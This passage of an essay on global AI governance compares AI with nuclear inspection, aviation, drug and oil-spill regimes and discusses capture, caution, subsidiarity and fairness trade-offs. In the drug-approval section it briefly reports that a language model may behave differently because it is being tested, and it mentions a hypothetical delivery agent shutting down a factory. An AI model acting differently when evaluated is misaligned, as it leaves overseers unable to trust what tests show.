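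The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The owner of the factory that a delivery agent shut down could claim compensation from the developer, so this draft comes closest to covering all four parts. But none of the proposals is law, and most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The European Union already has a fairly complete system, even though it has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU also has new product liability rules for individual victims. The EU shows that several countries can share an AI regulator, though its members first spent decades building common courts and a common market.

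### Inspectors, airliners and oil tankers

According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. AI differs from all three in ways that affect what a new institution could do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with the Holy See among its founding members. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check it with measurements, seals and cameras. They assume that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so they have a definite quantity to check for. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections.

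An AI inspector would have nothing like plutonium to look for, because someone can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives, and the copy gives off no radiation. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, because very few companies can make them. But as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, chip counts become a less reliable measure of what a laboratory can build.

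The nuclear treaty also recognises five countries as nuclear powers and bans its other members from having nuclear weapons. An AI version might let American and Chinese companies keep building frontier models but ban everyone else from doing so. That could be safer than a world where anybody can build them, but it conflicts with n. 109, where Leo questions a distribution of power in which some can train models and others are merely subjected to them.

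The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves more to its members. It sets minimum standards, while national regulators certify aircraft and license pilots. ICAO can't enforce its standards itself, but a country can refuse landing rights to airlines from a country with poor oversight, and few governments want their airlines to lose access to New York or London. Countries could refuse an untested AI service in a similar way, but they couldn't block an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

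Pilots also report many near misses. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report them to NASA in confidence, usually without a penalty for an honest mistake. Guterres wants countries to learn from serious AI incidents and near misses in the same way, according to Xinhua. Such reporting can conflict with accountability, because engineers who fear punishment will report less. Aviation handles this by denying protection for crimes and deliberate violations, and by letting passengers claim compensation whether or not the pilot was at fault. But AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes, since a program may reject the wrong applicants for years before anyone realizes.

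Aviation also shows how a good system can lose its independence. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing knew the plane better than the regulator did, just as an AI developer usually knows its model better than any official.

A company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and Schiff's bill would apply a similar rule to AI. Unlike a liver in a drug trial, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. People may also use one general model to write poems, run a warehouse and look for flaws in a bank's software, whereas a drug has a few stated uses.

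The rules for oil tanker spills are a better precedent for remedies. Under treaties that began in 1969, a ship's owner must pay for a spill up to a limit, usually without proof of carelessness, and larger ships must carry insurance. If that is not enough, an international fund pays the fishermen and hotel owners who lost money. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund. AI developers could contribute to a similar one in proportion to their computing power. It would work well for a visible accident like the factory shutdown, but badly for a job applicant who can't tell whether she was rejected because of a program or her own interview.

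### Countries that stay out

International institutions may accomplish little if the strongest countries refuse to join. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China has been friendlier to the UN's work and in 2025 proposed an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but if anything this makes American officials more suspicious.

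The United States and China had about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's incomplete 2025 count, so a body that neither joined would supervise only the remaining tenth. It could still set rules for how hospitals and police forces use AI, which would cover many of the people Leo worries about, but it could do little about a race between frontier developers. Including the great powers also has a drawback, because any one of them could block a binding text, as the weapons talks in Geneva showed.

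California can partly make up for a missing treaty, since several leading developers are based there. If its law makes OpenAI test a model more carefully, people in Kenya benefit too. But Kenyans cannot vote in California, so they get more safety without the participation Leo asks for.

Great powers sometimes accept limits when they fear the alternative more. The United States proposed the IAEA in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined it during the Cold War. In n. 218 Leo XIV calls for a "healthy realism" that starts from interests, fears and power and looks for verifiable guarantees. On this view, to agree on limits, American and Chinese officials would need to believe that an AI accident could hurt them both and that each could detect the other's cheating, but they wouldn't need to share a philosophy.

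The Holy See can help mainly by bringing people together. It offered its "presence and openness to dialogue" to the UN's July AI summit, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. Both sides may find it easier to trust because it has no AI industry to protect, but it can't offer either of them a guarantee.

### Capture, caution and local control

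A global body that did have power might use it badly. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to this because it would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Big developers might also support expensive tests that their smaller rivals could not afford.

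The agency could also be too cautious. People blame officials for approving something harmful, but hardly anyone blames them for delaying a useful product. After Congress tightened the rules for new drugs in 1962, the number reaching American patients each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that patients had lost more from the tighter rules than they had gained. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but officials do have an incentive to delay. The problem would be worse with a global agency than a national one, because patients could not turn to another country that had approved the treatment sooner.

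Leo told the legislators in August that their task was to guide innovation wisely and not to hinder it. He also said oversight can work at local, national and international levels, which is an application of subsidiarity. An international body might set tests for dangers that cross borders, such as AI helping someone make a virus. A country could decide who is liable for an accident, and a hospital could decide whether its nurses should use a chatbot. If each level keeps to its own work, a mistake by the international body does less damage.

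Leo can also use subsidiarity to answer people who fear that a global institution would take decisions away from communities. In n. 71 he says that the highest level in the digital world is the large technology companies, not the state, and these companies already decide much about daily life. When a school's software supplier changes the rules overnight, the school loses control to a distant company, even though no government is involved. An international standard that required the supplier to explain the change and allow an appeal would return some control to the school.

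However, n. 109 makes this harder, because Leo writes that communities must be able to make choices and corrections, not just oversee a system after others have set the standards. Poor countries usually get international standards from elsewhere, so they would need a real part in writing them and enough experts to test AI themselves. 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that Guterres said in Bridgetown that no single model suits every country and that countries need to be able to check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, added that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its own people. Xinhua reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries basic computing power. A chip pool could let Barbadian researchers find a fault that American testers missed, though it would not give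 Barbados the same influence as the United States.

In n. 64 Leo also defends the right of peoples to keep their own identity. A government could abuse this by calling censorship part of its national culture. Leo limits the protection to "legitimate" diversity, and under his principle of human dignity a country could not use custom to justify treating a minority as suspects. But an international body would still have to decide which differences are legitimate, and the countries with the most to hide would object.

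### How much people agree

Leo's claim that people know "many" of the right principles is modest, and there is good evidence for it. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Five principles each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But no principle appeared in all 84, and the guidelines differed widely on what each principle meant and how to apply it.

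A lending program shows how much can depend on the meaning of "fair". Suppose it assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would fail to repay a loan.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would not repay | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who would not repay | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who would repay | 20 | 8 |
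| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, and the program catches 60% of the bad risks in both, but a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to lose a loan as one in the second. No adjustment can make all three rates equal while the groups differ in repayment, unless the program flags no reliable borrowers or catches none of the bad risks. People who sincerely believe in fairness may still disagree about which of these rates matters most.

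An institution that regulated this lender would have to choose between versions of a known principle before applying it, and some people would lose their loans as a result. This makes n. 107 a better guide than the speech, because in n. 107 Leo asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks themselves.

People can still create institutions without first settling such disagreements. In n. 123 Leo gives the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of a shared language for human dignity. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into its philosophical basis, liked to repeat a colleague's explanation that they all agreed on the rights, provided nobody asked them why. A Muslim lawyer, a Chinese engineer and a Catholic bishop might likewise agree that a rejected borrower should get an explanation and a chance to appeal, but they would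 find it harder to agree on which error rate the bank should equalise.
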